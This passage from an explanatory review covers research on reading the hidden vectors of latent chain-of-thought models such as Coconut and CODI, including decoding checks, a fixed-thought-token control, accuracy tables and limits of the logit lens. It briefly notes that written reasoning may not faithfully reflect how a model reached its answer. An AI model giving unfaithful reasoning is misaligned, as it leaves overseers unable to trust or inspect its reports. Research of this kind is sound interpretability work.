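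Dilgren and Wiegreffe also changed numbers in the question and checked whether the decoded results changed to match. When every step had to pass all three of these checks, they could verify a full chain of steps in 67% of correct answers from the version of Coconut built on GPT-2. They don't claim that the model used these steps to reach its answer. On two sets of logic problems, the models almost always gave the same answer without any hidden vectors.

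### The same patterns without the feedback

Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, added a control that serves the same purpose as untrained networks do for probes. Their control model was trained like Coconut, but in every problem it received the same few learned "thought tokens" instead of its own hidden vectors. They tested models based on GPT-2 with and without the extra inputs.

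| Model | Graph problems | Without extra inputs | Arithmetic | Without extra inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Fixed thought tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

Earlier researchers had decoded several possible paths from Coconut's vectors on graph problems and concluded that the model searches them in parallel. The control showed the same pattern without any feedback, and removing the vectors barely changed Coconut's accuracy. In arithmetic, intermediate results were easier to decode from the control than from CODI. Decoding a number from a hidden vector is therefore weak evidence that feeding the vector back produced the number.

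Coconut's large drop in arithmetic shows that its hidden vectors matter there. Aswal and colleagues also copied all the vectors from a normal run into a run on a different problem, which moved the output strongly towards the normal run's answer. But they found that a variant of Coconut with partly shuffled training stages did better in arithmetic without its hidden vectors (39.1%) than with them (30.8%).

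Other attempts to read these vectors have been less successful. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) found that Coconut's vectors lie far from the embeddings of real tokens and concluded that they serve mainly as placeholders. That conclusion fits the graph problems above better than the arithmetic. According to *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026), training Coconut or CODI with more hidden steps can make the vectors nearly identical. In an example from *Lapras* (2026), a model for time series, each of six hidden vectors spread its probability over the equivalent of about 22 tokens, so no single word could represent it.

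The logit lens also has a more basic limitation, which is that it shows the token the model would have chosen at that point, but the model next uses the vector as input to the first layer, which normally receives embeddings. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that internal vectors are distributed differently from input embeddings, which makes readouts unreliable unless researchers train a decoder for the internal vectors.

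### What a token guarantees

Unlike a continuous vector, an input token comes from a known list of $V$ items. An inspector can record it exactly, replace it with each of the others and rerun the model. For GPT-2, this takes 50,256 runs for one position and about 2.5 billion for every combination of tokens at two positions, so complete checks are practical only for short inputs or small vocabularies, as with the counting programs that Lee and colleagues tested.

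A network may not use a token according to its ordinary meaning. Khashabi and colleagues note that when an algorithm searches for effective prompts made of real tokens, people often can't read the result. Dilgren and Wiegreffe caution that even fluent written reasoning isn't always faithful to how a model reached its answer.

The model with fixed thought tokens had the same extra tokens for every arithmetic problem, so a transcript of them would contain no information about any particular problem. Yet researchers could decode intermediate results from the hidden states at those positions, and removing the tokens lowered accuracy by 5 points.
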